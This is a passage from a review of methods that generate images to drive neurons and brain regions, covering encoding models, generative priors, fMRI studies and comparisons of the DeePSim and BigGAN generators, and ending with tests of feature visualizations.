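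Ponce and colleagues tested whether evolved images predict how neurons respond to photographs. They ranked photographs by how closely their fc6 features matched those of an evolved image, then showed a neuron the ten nearest, ten from the middle and the ten furthest. Neurons responded most strongly to the nearest. For neurons that prefer places, the best matches included espresso makers and moving vans, which share long, straight contours, so the preference crosses categories but people can still describe it.

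These successful predictions show that the evolved images carry information about the neurons. They don't show that every part of an image matters, since matching a few important features would be enough to rank the photographs correctly. Varying the image around the end of an evolution is more informative, and *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) reports that responses from V1 to posterior IT change smoothly there. Xiao and Kreiman also warn that an optimal image does not separate the features a neuron responds to from those it ignores. They recommend using evolved images to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with new images designed for the purpose.

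## Synthesizing images through a model of brain responses

An evolution uses recording time on every image it tries. Researchers can instead record first and search afterwards. They show an animal or a person many images, fit an *encoding model*, which predicts the response of a neuron or brain region to any image, and then optimize images against the model. The model provides a gradient, which a living neuron can't, and only computing time limits how many images the search can try. Researchers can then show the finished images to a brain and measure its response, but many studies report only the model's predictions.

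An encoding model usually has two parts. The core turns an image into features, and the readout combines them into a predicted response, with separate weights for each neuron or region. Brain recordings are scarce, so the core is often a network already trained to classify photographs, and researchers fit only the readout to the brain data.

### Images that exploit the model's errors

Every encoding model makes errors, and a search for the highest prediction tends to find images whose responses the model overestimates. Suppose a neuron's response to an image x is w·x, where w has length 1, and the fitted model has weights w + e, where e is an error of length 1 at right angles to w. If images can have a length of at most 1, the search selects the image that points along w + e. The model predicts a response of 1.41 to this image, but the neuron's actual response is 0.71. Predictions for random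 images would not have this bias, because the error would raise them as often as it lowered them.

A learned prior can help by excluding the part of the error that lies outside the generator's range. Suppose the generator's images vary along only a tenth of the dimensions, w lies within those dimensions, and the error is spread evenly over all dimensions. The squared length of the error then falls to a tenth of its original value, the prediction falls to 1.05, and the actual response rises to 0.95. But if only half of w's squared length lies within the generator's range, the actual response is 0.65, which is lower than without the prior.

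A prior also keeps the search close to the kind of image used to fit and test the model, usually natural photographs or film. An encoding model may predict responses to photographs well but responses to static very poorly. However, a prior can't remove errors that affect natural images too. If stripes and hooves always appeared together during the recordings, the model may attribute some of the response to hooves, and a generator trained on photographs will readily produce them.

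### Energy-guided diffusion for area V4

*Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) tests how much a diffusion prior helps, using recordings from 1,244 neurons in macaque V4. The paper uses two encoding models of these neurons. The fixed-position model has a core trained on photographs and takes each neuron's features from the same place in every image. The attention model has a small core trained only on the recordings, and the place it takes features from can change from image to image. This suits V4, where attention can shift a neuron's receptive field. The attention model's predictions correlated 12% better with the measured responses than the fixed-position model's did.

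Pierzchlewicz and colleagues add the gradient of the predicted response to each denoising step of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Like EnergyDPS, their method computes the response on the predicted clean image, because an encoding model for noisy images would require showing noisy images to the monkeys. The method scales the gradient to length 1, so a single setting, the energy scale, controls the strength of guidance. It also fixes the contrast of the image that the encoding model receives, because neurons respond strongly to contrast and the search would otherwise push it very high. They describe this fixed contrast as an additional prior.

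They compared the method with gradient ascent on pixels with a blurred gradient. For 90 neurons whose responses both models predicted well, they made images with one model and tested them on an independently trained copy of that model or on the other model. The table gives the average predicted response.

| Images made with | Images tested on | Gradient ascent | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
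| Fixed-position model | Its copy | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Fixed-position model | Attention model | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention model | Its copy | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention model | Fixed-position model | 4.42 | 5.50 |

Guided diffusion produced higher predicted responses than gradient ascent in every row, though the difference in the first row is not statistically significant. When the images were tested on the other model, its advantage was 19% and 24%. It also took 46 seconds per image instead of 219, presumably because it needs at most 100 steps and gradient ascent used 1,000. Speed matters for showing the images to the same neurons, since an electrode can lose a neuron's signal and a neuron's preferences can drift. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues had not yet done that, so all the responses in the table are predictions.

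Transfer between models is evidence about the neuron because the two models have different architectures and should make different mistakes. An image that exploits a quirk of one model is unlikely to excite the other, but a feature that both models learned from the neuron's responses should excite both.

By this test, the diffusion prior leaves much of the problem unsolved. The attention model predicts an average response of 10.56 to images made with its own copy, but only 6.53 to those made with the fixed-position model, a 38% drop. The fixed-position model's prediction falls by 53%, from 11.76 for images made with its own copy to 5.50 for those made with the attention model. Some of the lost response may be real, if the model that made the images captures something about the neuron that the other one misses.

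Successful transfer is also limited as evidence, because both models learned from the same recordings. If fur and eyes always appeared together in the images shown to the monkeys, both models could attribute a response to eyes when the neuron responds only to fur. An image with eyes would then transfer between the models despite the error. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues cite earlier warnings that priors can obscure a model's biases, and a natural-looking picture of an eye would hide this one. New recordings with fur and eyes shown separately would reveal it.

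The models have been tested once on real neurons, using responses from an earlier experiment in which monkeys viewed 48 images produced by gradient ascent on the fixed-position model. The attention model predicted these responses better than the fixed-position model did. The attention model is better in general, but gradient ascent may also have found images on which the fixed-position model was especially wrong.

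### Showing generated images to people

Most human studies use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing many neurons. The signal is slow, which makes a live search difficult, so these studies usually rely on encoding models. The unit they try to activate is a voxel or a whole region, such as the fusiform face area (FFA), which responds more to faces than to other objects.

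NeuroGen combines an encoding model with BigGAN-deep, a generative adversarial network that can produce images of a chosen category. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* by measuring people's brain responses in a scanner. They built the encoding models from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. They then averaged the eight models' predictions and showed the resulting images to six new people.

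The targets were a face region, a body region and a word region. For each, the participants saw the 40 photographs with the highest predictions out of 72,000, 40 images that NeuroGen had optimized for a high prediction, and 40 photographs and 40 generated images with average predictions. In all three regions, images with high predictions evoked stronger responses than those with average predictions. This is a fairly easy test, since any clear face should excite a face region more than an average picture. It shows that the method finds the right category, but gives little evidence about the details of the images.

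The generated images did about as well as the best photographs in the face and body regions, but worse in the word region. Gu and colleagues attribute the worse result to BigGAN-deep, which was not trained to produce text. The search mostly returned objects that normally have writing on them, such as speedometers, bottles and watches, but the writing was illegible. The best photographs showed readable text, for example on road signs. Someone who saw only the generated images might conclude that the region responds to dials and bottles.

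The generator may also have raised one region's response. In two rounds of scanning, a face region near the front of the temporal lobe responded more to the generated images than to the best photographs, although the images were made for the FFA. Gu and colleagues suggest that the generated faces are more novel and may demand more attention. BigGAN-deep's faces are not completely lifelike, so the region may be responding partly to their flaws. Showing people equally odd faces that the model does not predict will excite the region would help to test this.

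In the second round, Gu and colleagues fitted a separate encoding model for each participant and generated images for that person's FFA. These images did not excite the FFA significantly more than images made for the other participants, but they excited three later face regions more. The gap between high-prediction and average images was larger where the model predicted a person's responses better.

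### BrainDiVE

BrainDiVE replaces the adversarial network with a diffusion model and guides it with the gradient of an fMRI encoding model. The first version, from 2023, relied on predicted responses. *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex* (Henderson, Luo and colleagues, 2026) then measured responses to BrainDiVE's images in 12 new people. The images activated the targeted regions and produced significantly greater category selectivity than natural images did.

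They also excited the FFA and another face region, the occipital face area (OFA), to different degrees. This is a harder test than exciting a region more than average pictures do, because simply including a face would excite both regions. *NeuroVolve* (2025) extends such combined goals by optimizing images in the embedding space of a vision-language model to activate several regions together or suppress particular voxels.

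BrainDiVE's images exaggerate certain low-level and mid-level image statistics. Henderson and colleagues take this as a sign that the brain regions respond to continuous directions in a feature space. That would explain why the images produce greater selectivity than photographs. But if an image exaggerates several statistics together, the region's response doesn't show which of them it depends on.

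The categories in the images do not seem to depend on one particular encoding model. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) put a different model into BrainDiVE and generated 200 images for each group of regions. The five images with the highest predicted responses for each group again showed the categories that earlier research had linked to those regions, though actual brain responses to the images were not measured.

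In a broader evaluation, Ruolin Wang and colleagues tested 126 encoding models of face, place and body regions on eight fMRI datasets. They reported in a talk listed in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026) that the models did not predict responses to synthetic stimuli or videos, and that even the best often failed to reproduce well-known experimental findings.

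This need not contradict the successful scanner experiments. To select images that excite a face region more than average pictures do, a model only has to rank very different images correctly. Predicting how the response changes from one synthetic face to another is harder, and any conclusion drawn from the details of a generated face depends on the model's ability to do it.

### Editing a photograph

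García Cerdas, Sartzetaki and colleagues (2025), in *BrainACTIV*, point out that images generated from fresh noise share the features a region prefers but also contain features that the generator produced at random. Without a point of comparison, a viewer can't easily separate them. BrainACTIV therefore edits a real photograph, much as DiG-IN does for its neuron counterfactuals:

1. A linear encoding model predicts a region's response from the photograph's CLIP embedding z, as w·z/|z| + b. The direction w raises the prediction and −w lowers it.
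2. Since w doesn't resemble the embedding of a real photograph, the method replaces it with a weighted average of the embeddings of 400,000 natural images. The weights grow exponentially with an image's similarity to w.
3. The method rotates the photograph's embedding part of the way towards this average.
4. It adds noise to the photograph, and Stable Diffusion removes the noise while following the rotated embedding.

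The second step amounts to taking the mean of a tilted distribution, with similarity to w as the activation and β = 100. Features that usually accompany the preferred content can therefore enter the edit before the diffusion model generates an image. If a region responds to faces, for example, the average may also include the shoulders and clothes that tend to appear with them.

García Cerdas and colleagues edited 120 photographs for each of six regions and scored the results with two other encoding models, neither of which uses CLIP. The predicted responses changed as intended, and the edits brought out the expected faces, bodies, words and places. The researchers did not scan anyone to check these predictions.

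They argue that starting from a photograph guarantees that the changes come from the brain objective and not from chance. This is too strong, because stronger edits add more noise, and Stable Diffusion has to redraw whatever the noise destroys. Comparing the version that raises the response with the one that lowers it is safer than comparing either with the original, since both were redrawn equally.

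In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) question BrainACTIV's assumption that lowering a response is the exact reverse of raising it. Their method, Vis-Lens, trains a variational autoencoder on CLIP embeddings. It pulls the codes of images that evoked an above-average response towards one centre and the rest towards another, instead of pulling all codes towards a single centre. The pull is stronger for more extreme responses. To edit an image, Vis-Lens moves its code towards one of the centres, decodes it into an embedding and passes that to Stable Diffusion.

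The table gives the predicted change in each region's response, in standard deviations. TE2p is in the temporal lobe, and IP0 and IP1 are in the parietal lobe. EBA responds most strongly to bodies, and OPA to places.

| Region | Raising, Vis-Lens | Raising, BrainACTIV | Lowering, Vis-Lens | Lowering, BrainACTIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TE2p | 0.242 | 0.207 | −0.136 | 0.149 |
| IP0 | 0.498 | 0.463 | −0.699 | 0.186 |
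| IP1 | 0.153 | 0.044 | −0.073 | 0.092 |
| OFA | 1.052 | 1.155 | −0.660 | 0.213 |
| FFA | 0.891 | 0.976 | −0.580 | −0.484 |
| EBA | 0.963 | 1.160 | −0.810 | −0.669 |
| OPA | 0.699 | 0.699 | −0.824 | −0.172 |

BrainACTIV raises responses as well as or better than Vis-Lens in the four regions with well-known category preferences, and Vis-Lens does better in the other three. The methods differ much more in lowering responses. In four of the seven regions, and in V1, V2, V3 and V4, the images BrainACTIV made to lower the response raised it instead. The images were scored with a different encoding model from the one used to make them, so in these cases the two models predicted changes in opposite directions.

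Part of this failure may come from how Zhao and colleagues set up the comparison. They describe BrainACTIV as moving the embedding directly along w or −w and do not mention the averaging over natural images. They also start Stable Diffusion from pure noise, which discards the layout of the original photograph. García Cerdas and colleagues, who included the averaging and kept part of the layout, reported that they could lower predicted responses as well as raise them.

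Zhao and colleagues also scored Vis-Lens images with an encoding model of a different person. The results were similar for most regions, but in the word area the predicted increase shrank from 0.867 to 0.648 and the predicted decrease from −0.279 to −0.089. They did not measure brain responses to the generated images. Both people's models were built from the Natural Scenes Dataset, as were the models used in NeuroGen and BrainACTIV. The dataset's participants mostly saw different photographs, but all the photographs came from one collection, so the models may share mistakes about features that tend to occur together in that collection.

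### Images for the amygdala

Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the amygdala, a group of nuclei involved in emotion, rather than the visual cortex. They built their encoding model using a network trained to recognize the emotional content of scenes and fMRI recordings of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer*. An evolutionary algorithm then searched the codes of the DeePSim generator for images with high predicted responses in the whole amygdala or one of its four subregions.

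The encoding model's predictions had an average correlation of only about 0.05 with the measured activity of amygdala voxels, compared with 0.22 in early visual cortex. The model therefore accounts for roughly 0.25% of the variation in amygdala voxels. Much of the rest is probably noise that no model could predict, but with so weak a fit, the direction of the search could be quite wrong.

Even so, the images differed systematically. A classifier was 70% accurate at identifying which of the four subregions an image was made for. When Jang and Kragel divided the amygdala's voxels into four random groups and repeated the procedure, accuracy fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected by chance. The generator and the search were the same in both cases, so the differences between the images must come from differences between the subregions' recorded signals.

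The control doesn't show that those differences reflect what the neurons prefer. Neighbouring voxels also share effects of blood flow and head movement, which random groups average out. Dividing the amygdala into compact pieces that ignore its anatomy would be a better control. All 20 people watched the same film, so a coincidence in the film could affect everyone's model in the same way. Jang and Kragel tested the images only on the encoding models, so the responses are predictions.

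### The same regions without a generator

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, synthesize images from an encoding model without a learned prior. They fitted the model to fMRI responses to two hours of film clips, using about 78,000 features from many layers of the classifier Inception V3. Their search adjusts the waves that make up the image, which favours smooth patterns, and randomly crops and rotates the image at each step. It also subtracts the average weights of all the target regions, so that each image shows what distinguishes its region from the others.

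The study measured responses to images made for five regions. In each of two participants, four regions responded most strongly to the images made for them, though the difference was statistically significant in three regions for one participant and only in the FFA for the other. Images were also made from the average predictions for four people and shown to four others. In that test, the difference was significant for the FFA, the EBA and the early visual area V3.

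Preferences for faces, bodies and places appear both with and without a generator. Images for the FFA contain facial features, those for the EBA contain bodies, and those for place regions resemble buildings, streets or receding ground. A generator trained on photographs can't be the only source of these categories. The agreement is more convincing because Shinkle and Lescroart also used different recordings and a different encoding model from the generator-based studies. They did not target a word region, so the agreement does not cover words.

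The agreement covers only the category, not the finished picture. Without a generator, the images for face regions are mostly eyes, mouths and face-like parts, so the complete, well-lit head in a diffusion image probably isn't necessary for the response. Researchers also knew beforehand which regions prefer faces, bodies and places, so anyone could recognize a successful image.

There is no such check in less familiar parts of the brain. *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* (2025) used encoding models and diffusion-made images to look for preferences in small areas throughout the brain. It found some preferences that seem to combine several concepts, but tested them only on predicted responses. Shinkle and Lescroart's images for single voxels pointed to two unfamiliar areas, one in the parietal lobe that seems to prefer scenes and one in the visual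 cortex that seems to prefer bodies. Another group had recently found the scene area by other means, but the body area still needs to be tested in a scanner.

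## Driving the same unit with two different generators

The evidence that face regions prefer faces with and without a generator came from separate studies, which used different recordings and encoding models. A cleaner comparison keeps the unit fixed and changes only the generator. Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce made this comparison in living neurons in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026). In each session, they ran two evolutions for one recording site, one through the DeePSim generator and one through BigGAN, the kind of adversarial network NeuroGen uses.

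### What each generator tends to draw

DeePSim's codes have 4,096 numbers, although about 500 directions account for nearly all the visible variation. Most of its images look like textures and don't contain a complete object. BigGAN's codes have 256 numbers. Half of them specify the class. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has its own vector, and points between these vectors give mixtures of classes. The other half control variation within a class, such as pose and size.

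Wang and Ponce measured how photographic the images are with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and variation of two image sets' features inside the Inception network. Identical sets score 0. Compared with ImageNet photographs, BigGAN's images scored 10 when generated from its standard class vectors, DeePSim's images scored 197, and white noise scored about 416. An evolution can move away from the standard class vectors, and BigGAN's images from random class vectors scored 44, about the same as COCO, another collection of photographs.

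However, DeePSim is much more flexible. For each of 101 photographs from a different collection, Wang and Ponce searched each generator's codes for the closest pixel-by-pixel match. The median correlation between the photograph and its reconstruction was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN often got the overall colours right but put a single, vaguely human figure in the middle, whatever the photograph showed.

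BigGAN is a stronger prior than DeePSim. If a site responds to a curved edge, DeePSim can generate the edge with little around it, but BigGAN will probably have to generate an object that contains one.

### Two evolutions at once

The electrodes were in V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT) of two monkeys. Each evolution had its own copy of CMA-ES and started from 30 images. Wang and Ponce randomly mixed the two sets of images within each generation, so a change in the monkey's attention or recording quality would affect both evolutions. The search maximized the firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after an image appeared.

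They ran 170 paired evolutions and kept 154, excluding sessions that were unstable or shorter than 15 generations. An evolution counted as successful if the response in some pair of consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two. The table also gives the number of generations DeePSim needed to reach 80% of its eventual increase, and the final responses as a share of the site's highest average response in any generation. The final responses cover only sessions in which both evolutions succeeded under a slightly looser threshold.

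| | V1 | V4 | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 | 38 | 106 |
| Successful with DeePSim | 10 | 37 | 67 |
| Successful with BigGAN | 0 | 20 | 65 |
| Generations needed, DeePSim | 10.1 | 14.3 | 22.1 |
| Final response, DeePSim | – | 0.898 | 0.821 |
| Final response, BigGAN | – | 0.784 | 0.820 |

In V1, DeePSim ended with significantly higher activation than BigGAN, although this result is based on only ten sessions. BigGAN's images are full of edges, and its first images excited V1 sites more than DeePSim's did, but DeePSim overtook it within a few generations. This is probably because BigGAN can't easily adjust one edge. To rotate a contour inside a small receptive field, it may have to change the pose of a whole animal, which changes everything else in the receptive field.

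This is a real case of a generator whose range doesn't suit the unit. In the example with stripes and hooves, a low activation revealed the problem only to someone who already knew that a higher one was possible. Here, the results from the second generator show that it was possible. Someone who had used only BigGAN in V1 would have seen ten searches fail and couldn't have told whether the generator or the recordings were at fault.

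In PIT the two generators succeeded about equally often, but not always at the same sites. Both evolutions succeeded in 52 sessions and neither did in 26. Only DeePSim succeeded in 15 sessions and only BigGAN in 13, together about a quarter of the total. Success with one generator made success with the other more likely, and Wang and Ponce suggest that signal quality and responsiveness partly explain this.

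BigGAN was also faster in PIT, needing 17.7 generations to DeePSim's 22.3 when both evolutions succeeded. This alone is weak evidence about the neurons, because a code of 256 numbers should be easier to search than one of 4,096, and BigGAN needed its own step size, which Wang and Ponce tuned on artificial units. The difference between areas is better evidence. With the same generators and settings, DeePSim clearly outperformed BigGAN in V1 and V4 but only matched it in PIT, so something about the recording sites must differ.

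### Early and late responses

In PIT, images from the two generators drew equal responses on average, but the timing differed. Wang and Ponce divided the response into 10-millisecond windows. DeePSim's images drew the stronger response from 50 to 90 milliseconds after the image appeared, and BigGAN's did from 110 milliseconds onwards. In V4, DeePSim's images drew the stronger response until about 110 milliseconds, after which the responses were similar.

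John (2026), in *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, takes this as a sign that object perception unfolds over time. That may well be true, and the delay in PIT fits the idea, but the two sets of images also differ in contrast, brightness, colour and sharpness, and neurons usually respond sooner to higher contrast. Repeating the measurement at matched contrast would show how much of the delay depends on objects.

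### A bird on grass and a brown curve

For one PIT site, the BigGAN evolution began with an alpaca-like shape and ended with a bird-like creature standing on grass. The DeePSim evolution, driven by the same site in the same session, began with shapeless textures and ended with a brown curved surface. The bird's neck has a similar curved edge. The site responded about equally to the final images from the two evolutions, with no significant difference.

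A researcher with only the BigGAN image might have called this a bird site and wondered about the grass, as with the lawn mower. Wang tells John that labels such as "cat neuron" can be "a trap". The DeePSim image shows little more than a curve but evokes an equally strong response, so neither a whole bird nor a lawn is necessary. This argument needs only two images that evoke similar responses, one of which lacks the feature in question, and the images don't have to look alike.

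Wang and Ponce also claim that the two images share local features and that the site responds to these features. In another PIT example, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, while DeePSim produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place. Anyone comparing two complicated pictures will find something in common, so Wang and Ponce tested whether images from the same site are more alike than images from different sites.

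For the first test, they fitted a linear model at each of 13 × 13 positions in an image to predict the site's response from the features that AlexNet's fifth layer computes there. They call the map of how well each position predicts the response an attribution mask, and it indicates which part of the images matters. The masks from the two evolutions had a median correlation of 0.13 when the site was the same and 0.004 when the sites were different.

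The difference is statistically clear, but 0.13 is a weak correlation, and it may not reflect shared features. A site has the same receptive field in both evolutions, so the two masks could overlap even if the images had different things in that spot. The models' weights are more relevant, because they show which features predict the response. Wang and Ponce report that the median correlation between weights was 0.034 for the same site and 0.003 for different sites. (The methods section describes only a correlation between weights, so it isn't certain that the 0.13 refers to masks.) Noise in the fitted weights will have lowered both figures, but the measured similarity in features is very small.

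The second test compares whole images, using features from a late layer of an adversarially robust ResNet-50. The best DeePSim and BigGAN images had an average similarity of 0.414 when they came from the same site and 0.397 when they came from different sites. The difference of 0.017 is about a fifth of the standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a same-site pair would be more alike than a different-site pair about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

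Even this small difference may not be entirely due to individual sites. The number of different-site pairs, 23,562, is what you get by pairing each of the 154 sessions with every other one. By the session counts in the table, nearly half of these pairs combine sites from different areas, such as V1 and PIT. Images evolved in V1 probably resemble each other more than they resemble images from PIT, which would lower the average for different sites. Comparing each site only with others in its own area would remove this problem.

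Other versions of the test gave similar results. Wang and Ponce fitted a model to each evolution and optimized a new image using that model, which should emphasize the features that mattered and drop the rest. Similarity rose to 0.539 for the same site and 0.521 for different sites, but the gap barely changed. They also measured how strongly the resemblance between two images was concentrated in one spot, and got 0.0017 for the same site and 0.0016 for different sites.

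There is also good reason to expect low similarity values. The comparison of whole images included every session, even those where one or both evolutions had failed, and little can be learned about a site from a failed evolution. If two images share only a small patch, it will also have little effect on a measure of the whole image. The statistics therefore support a weak version of the claim, that on average the same site drives two very different generators toward slightly similar images. They don't establish that any particular patch is what a site responds to.

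With a score of 0.397, DeePSim and BigGAN images from different recording sites are almost as similar as those from the same site. Most of the similarity that this measure detects must therefore come from something other than the shared site, such as what the two generators have in common.

### One shared feature or several unrelated ones

Two different images may also produce equal responses because the site responds to several unrelated things and each generator found the one it draws most easily. In research on artificial networks, *superposition* is the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. The results count against this being the whole explanation, because two images from one site would then be no more alike than two images from different sites.

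The results fit a mixture of the two explanations quite well, though. The mask correlations for the same site ranged from −0.18 to 0.60, so some sites may have a single local feature while others respond to two or more unrelated ones. Wang and Ponce favour shared local features but accept that superposition may still occur in certain time windows. They found that the more the two images differed, the more the time courses of the responses differed. The correlation between image similarity and the difference in time course was −0.29, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. One would expect this if some sites respond to one feature early and another later.

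Researchers dispute how common superposition is in artificial networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples from image models, including a circuit that Cammarata had helped discover. In that circuit, the network seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons for later use, but no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata also retrained the network from those early studies with more modern design choices, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

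If Cammarata is right, superposition is a less likely explanation for any single neuron's responses, assuming that brains resemble these networks in this respect. But most of the electrodes in the monkeys picked up several neurons. One neuron might respond to the bird and another to the brown curve, and the combined signal would look like a single unit with two unrelated preferences. Repeating the comparison using only well-isolated single neurons would address this. Erasing the shared patch from both images and measuring the responses again would be a more direct check.

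### The same comparison in artificial networks

Wang and Ponce also ran the paired evolutions on units in four image classifiers, taking 50 units from each main layer and repeating each search ten times per generator. DeePSim reached higher activations in every layer. Searches with gradients gave the same result. Over 97,730 runs on two versions of ResNet-50, with various optimizers and settings, the median activation was 5.22 with DeePSim and 1.115 with BigGAN.

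DeePSim images activated even the output units, which represent ImageNet classes, more strongly than BigGAN images did, even though BigGAN was trained on those classes and can generate a convincing image of each. A more convincing image of a class can therefore activate that class's unit less. The difference in activation between the two generators shrank in deeper layers but never disappeared as it did in PIT.

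Wang and Ponce conclude that current networks rely on texture more than the brain does. They may be right, but other differences between the two experiments could also contribute to the result. DeePSim may suit artificial networks unusually well if, as Xiao and Kreiman suggested, the networks' activations depend almost linearly on its codes.

One of Wang and Ponce's analyses counts against this suggestion. They tried to predict the activations of all 21,096 units in CaffeNet with a linear function of the code. This worked better for BigGAN's codes than for DeePSim's, especially for deep units and for the half of the code that specifies the class. A simple relationship between code and activation evidently isn't enough to reach the highest activations. DeePSim's wider range of images seems a better explanation, since it includes many that excite a unit without looking like photographs.

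Noise may also matter. Artificial units respond identically to the same image every time, so a search can keep making small improvements in a code with thousands of numbers. A search guided by noisy spike counts may level off earlier, and the loss is probably greater for the longer code. Some of DeePSim's advantage could disappear in PIT for that reason alone. Adding realistic noise to the artificial units, as Xiao and Kreiman did in their tests, would show how much of the advantage remains.

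### Tuning curves around an evolved image

An evolved image is a single point in the space of codes. To find out which changes to it affect the response, Wang and Ponce started from the average code z* of the last BigGAN generation and moved away from it in a straight line:

r(α) = f(G(z* + αv))

Here f is the site's firing rate, v is a direction in the space of codes and α is the distance along it. The result is a *tuning curve*, a graph of the response as one property of the image changes.

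The directions come from a method in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021). Let D measure how different two images look. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of D(G(z*), G(z* + δ)) with respect to the small change δ, at δ = 0, so vᵀHv measures how quickly the picture changes along v. The eigenvectors of H are orthogonal directions that can be ranked from the most visible change to the least. Among the directions that control variation within a class, the strongest change a head's orientation, size or distance, and weaker ones change the background or shading. More than half of the people in a perception test saw no change along the weakest directions.

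For each site, Wang and Ponce took ten directions from each half of the code. They adjusted α until the images were at fixed visual distances from the centre, up to 0.40 on either side, because equal steps in a code don't produce equal changes in the image. They ran 55 of these experiments in four monkeys.

| | After evolutions that raised the response strongly | After weaker evolutions |
|---|---|---|
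| Directions that significantly changed the response | 342 of 660 | 103 of 436 |
| Of these, bell-shaped curves | 52% | 25% |
| Of these, steadily rising or falling curves | 12% | 36% |
| Average distance of the peak from the centre | 0.178 | 0.253 |

Tuning should be bell-shaped near a peak, where every direction leads down, and ramp-like partway up. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, had already found smooth, bell-shaped tuning around images evolved with DeePSim, while other researchers had reported ramps for neurons that prefer faces. The new results suggest that both findings can be right, because the shape depends on where in image space the tuning is measured.

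If the peak were equally likely to fall on any of the nine tested positions, its distance from the centre (last row) would average about 0.25. After a weak evolution, the final image is no closer to the peak than chance would predict. After a strong one, it is closer, but many curves still peak some distance from it.

Tuning curves also help to separate the unit's contribution from the generator's. Even after a strong evolution, 48% of the directions had no significant effect on the response. If a direction replaces the grass behind the bird and the firing rate stays the same, the grass probably came from BigGAN. However, each image appeared only five to seven times, so a small effect could go unnoticed. A direction may also change several things together, so a falling curve may not show which change was responsible.

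### When agreement between generators is evidence

If two generators with different biases both produce a feature for the same unit, the feature is more likely to come from the unit. In the example with stripes and hooves, the unit responds only to stripes, and the tilted distribution had a mean of (2, 1.6) when stripes and hooves had a correlation of 0.8 in the generator's images. With a second generator in which they are uncorrelated, the mean would be (2, 0). Stripes appear in both sets of images and hooves in only one, so a viewer would correctly attribute the stripes to the unit.

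Now suppose the second generator has a correlation of 0.5. Its mean is then (2, 1), and hooves appear in both sets even though they still don't affect the unit's activation.

Comparing the images with those from other units does not solve this problem. The comparison does rule out features that a generator adds for every unit, such as a round object in the middle. But hooves would appear only for units that respond to stripes or to something else that goes with hooves. Images for a wheel unit would have no hooves, so the two generators would seem to confirm that the stripe unit responds specifically to hooves.

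DeePSim and BigGAN are both open to this kind of error because both learned from ImageNet. Features that usually occur together in ImageNet could appear together in both of a site's images. DeePSim can draw isolated fragments, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The two evolutions also use the same optimization algorithm and the same method of scoring responses, so any bias in those would affect both.

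Disagreement is hard to interpret as well. A feature that appears in only one image may be unnecessary, or the other generator may be unable to produce it. In V1, BigGAN failed to find images that raised the response, so the patterns DeePSim found there shouldn't be discounted just because BigGAN's images lacked them. A feature's absence from one image is evidence against its importance only if that image excites the unit about as strongly, as the brown curve did.

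The comparison also does not show which property of a generator matters. DeePSim and BigGAN differ in architecture, training objective and the features their codes represent, and Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they did not separate these differences. They use "texture" and "object" as convenient labels for all of them together. They propose changing one component at a time, and also trying diffusion models.

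Varying the generators' training photographs would be the most useful way to tell which features of the images are due to the unit rather than the generator. Xiao and Kreiman compared versions of the fc6 generator trained on objects and on scenes, but they looked at how strongly the images activated the units, not what the images had in common.

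## Testing whether generated images reflect what the unit detects

Two generators trained on the same photographs can both add hooves that aren't needed to activate the unit, so agreement between them needs support from other evidence. Several tests can provide it, and they catch different errors.

### Activation compared with photographs

The easiest test is to compare the generated image's activation with the highest activation in a large collection of photographs. An activation far below that level suggests that the search failed or that the generator can't produce the kind of image that activates the unit most strongly. A high activation doesn't show which parts of the image are responsible for it.

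A higher activation doesn't make an image more informative, either. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, a generator-free method that was later compared with EnergyDPS. MACO treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at the average for natural photographs and adjusts only how the waves line up, while randomly cropping the image and adding noise. For the class outputs of a vision transformer, leaving out the cropping and noise raised the average score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images look less like photographs of the class, so choosing images by activation alone would favour the less recognizable ones.

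Some units don't respond to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) counted these "silent" units in three networks of the ResNet family. Between 2.3% and 4.4% of units stayed at zero for every image in ImageNet's training set, as did 0.2% to 0.7% of whole channels. Yet the images optimized for silent channels looked much like those for other channels. If a generated image activates a silent channel even slightly, saying that it activates the channel more than any photograph would be true but misleading. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting how strongly the photographs activate the unit.

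### Predicting which photographs excite a unit

If an image explains a unit, people who have seen the image should be able to predict how the unit responds to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels of the classifier Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In each trial of the first experiment, participants saw reference images that strongly excited a channel and others that excited it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite it. The two photographs came from the top and bottom of the channel's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

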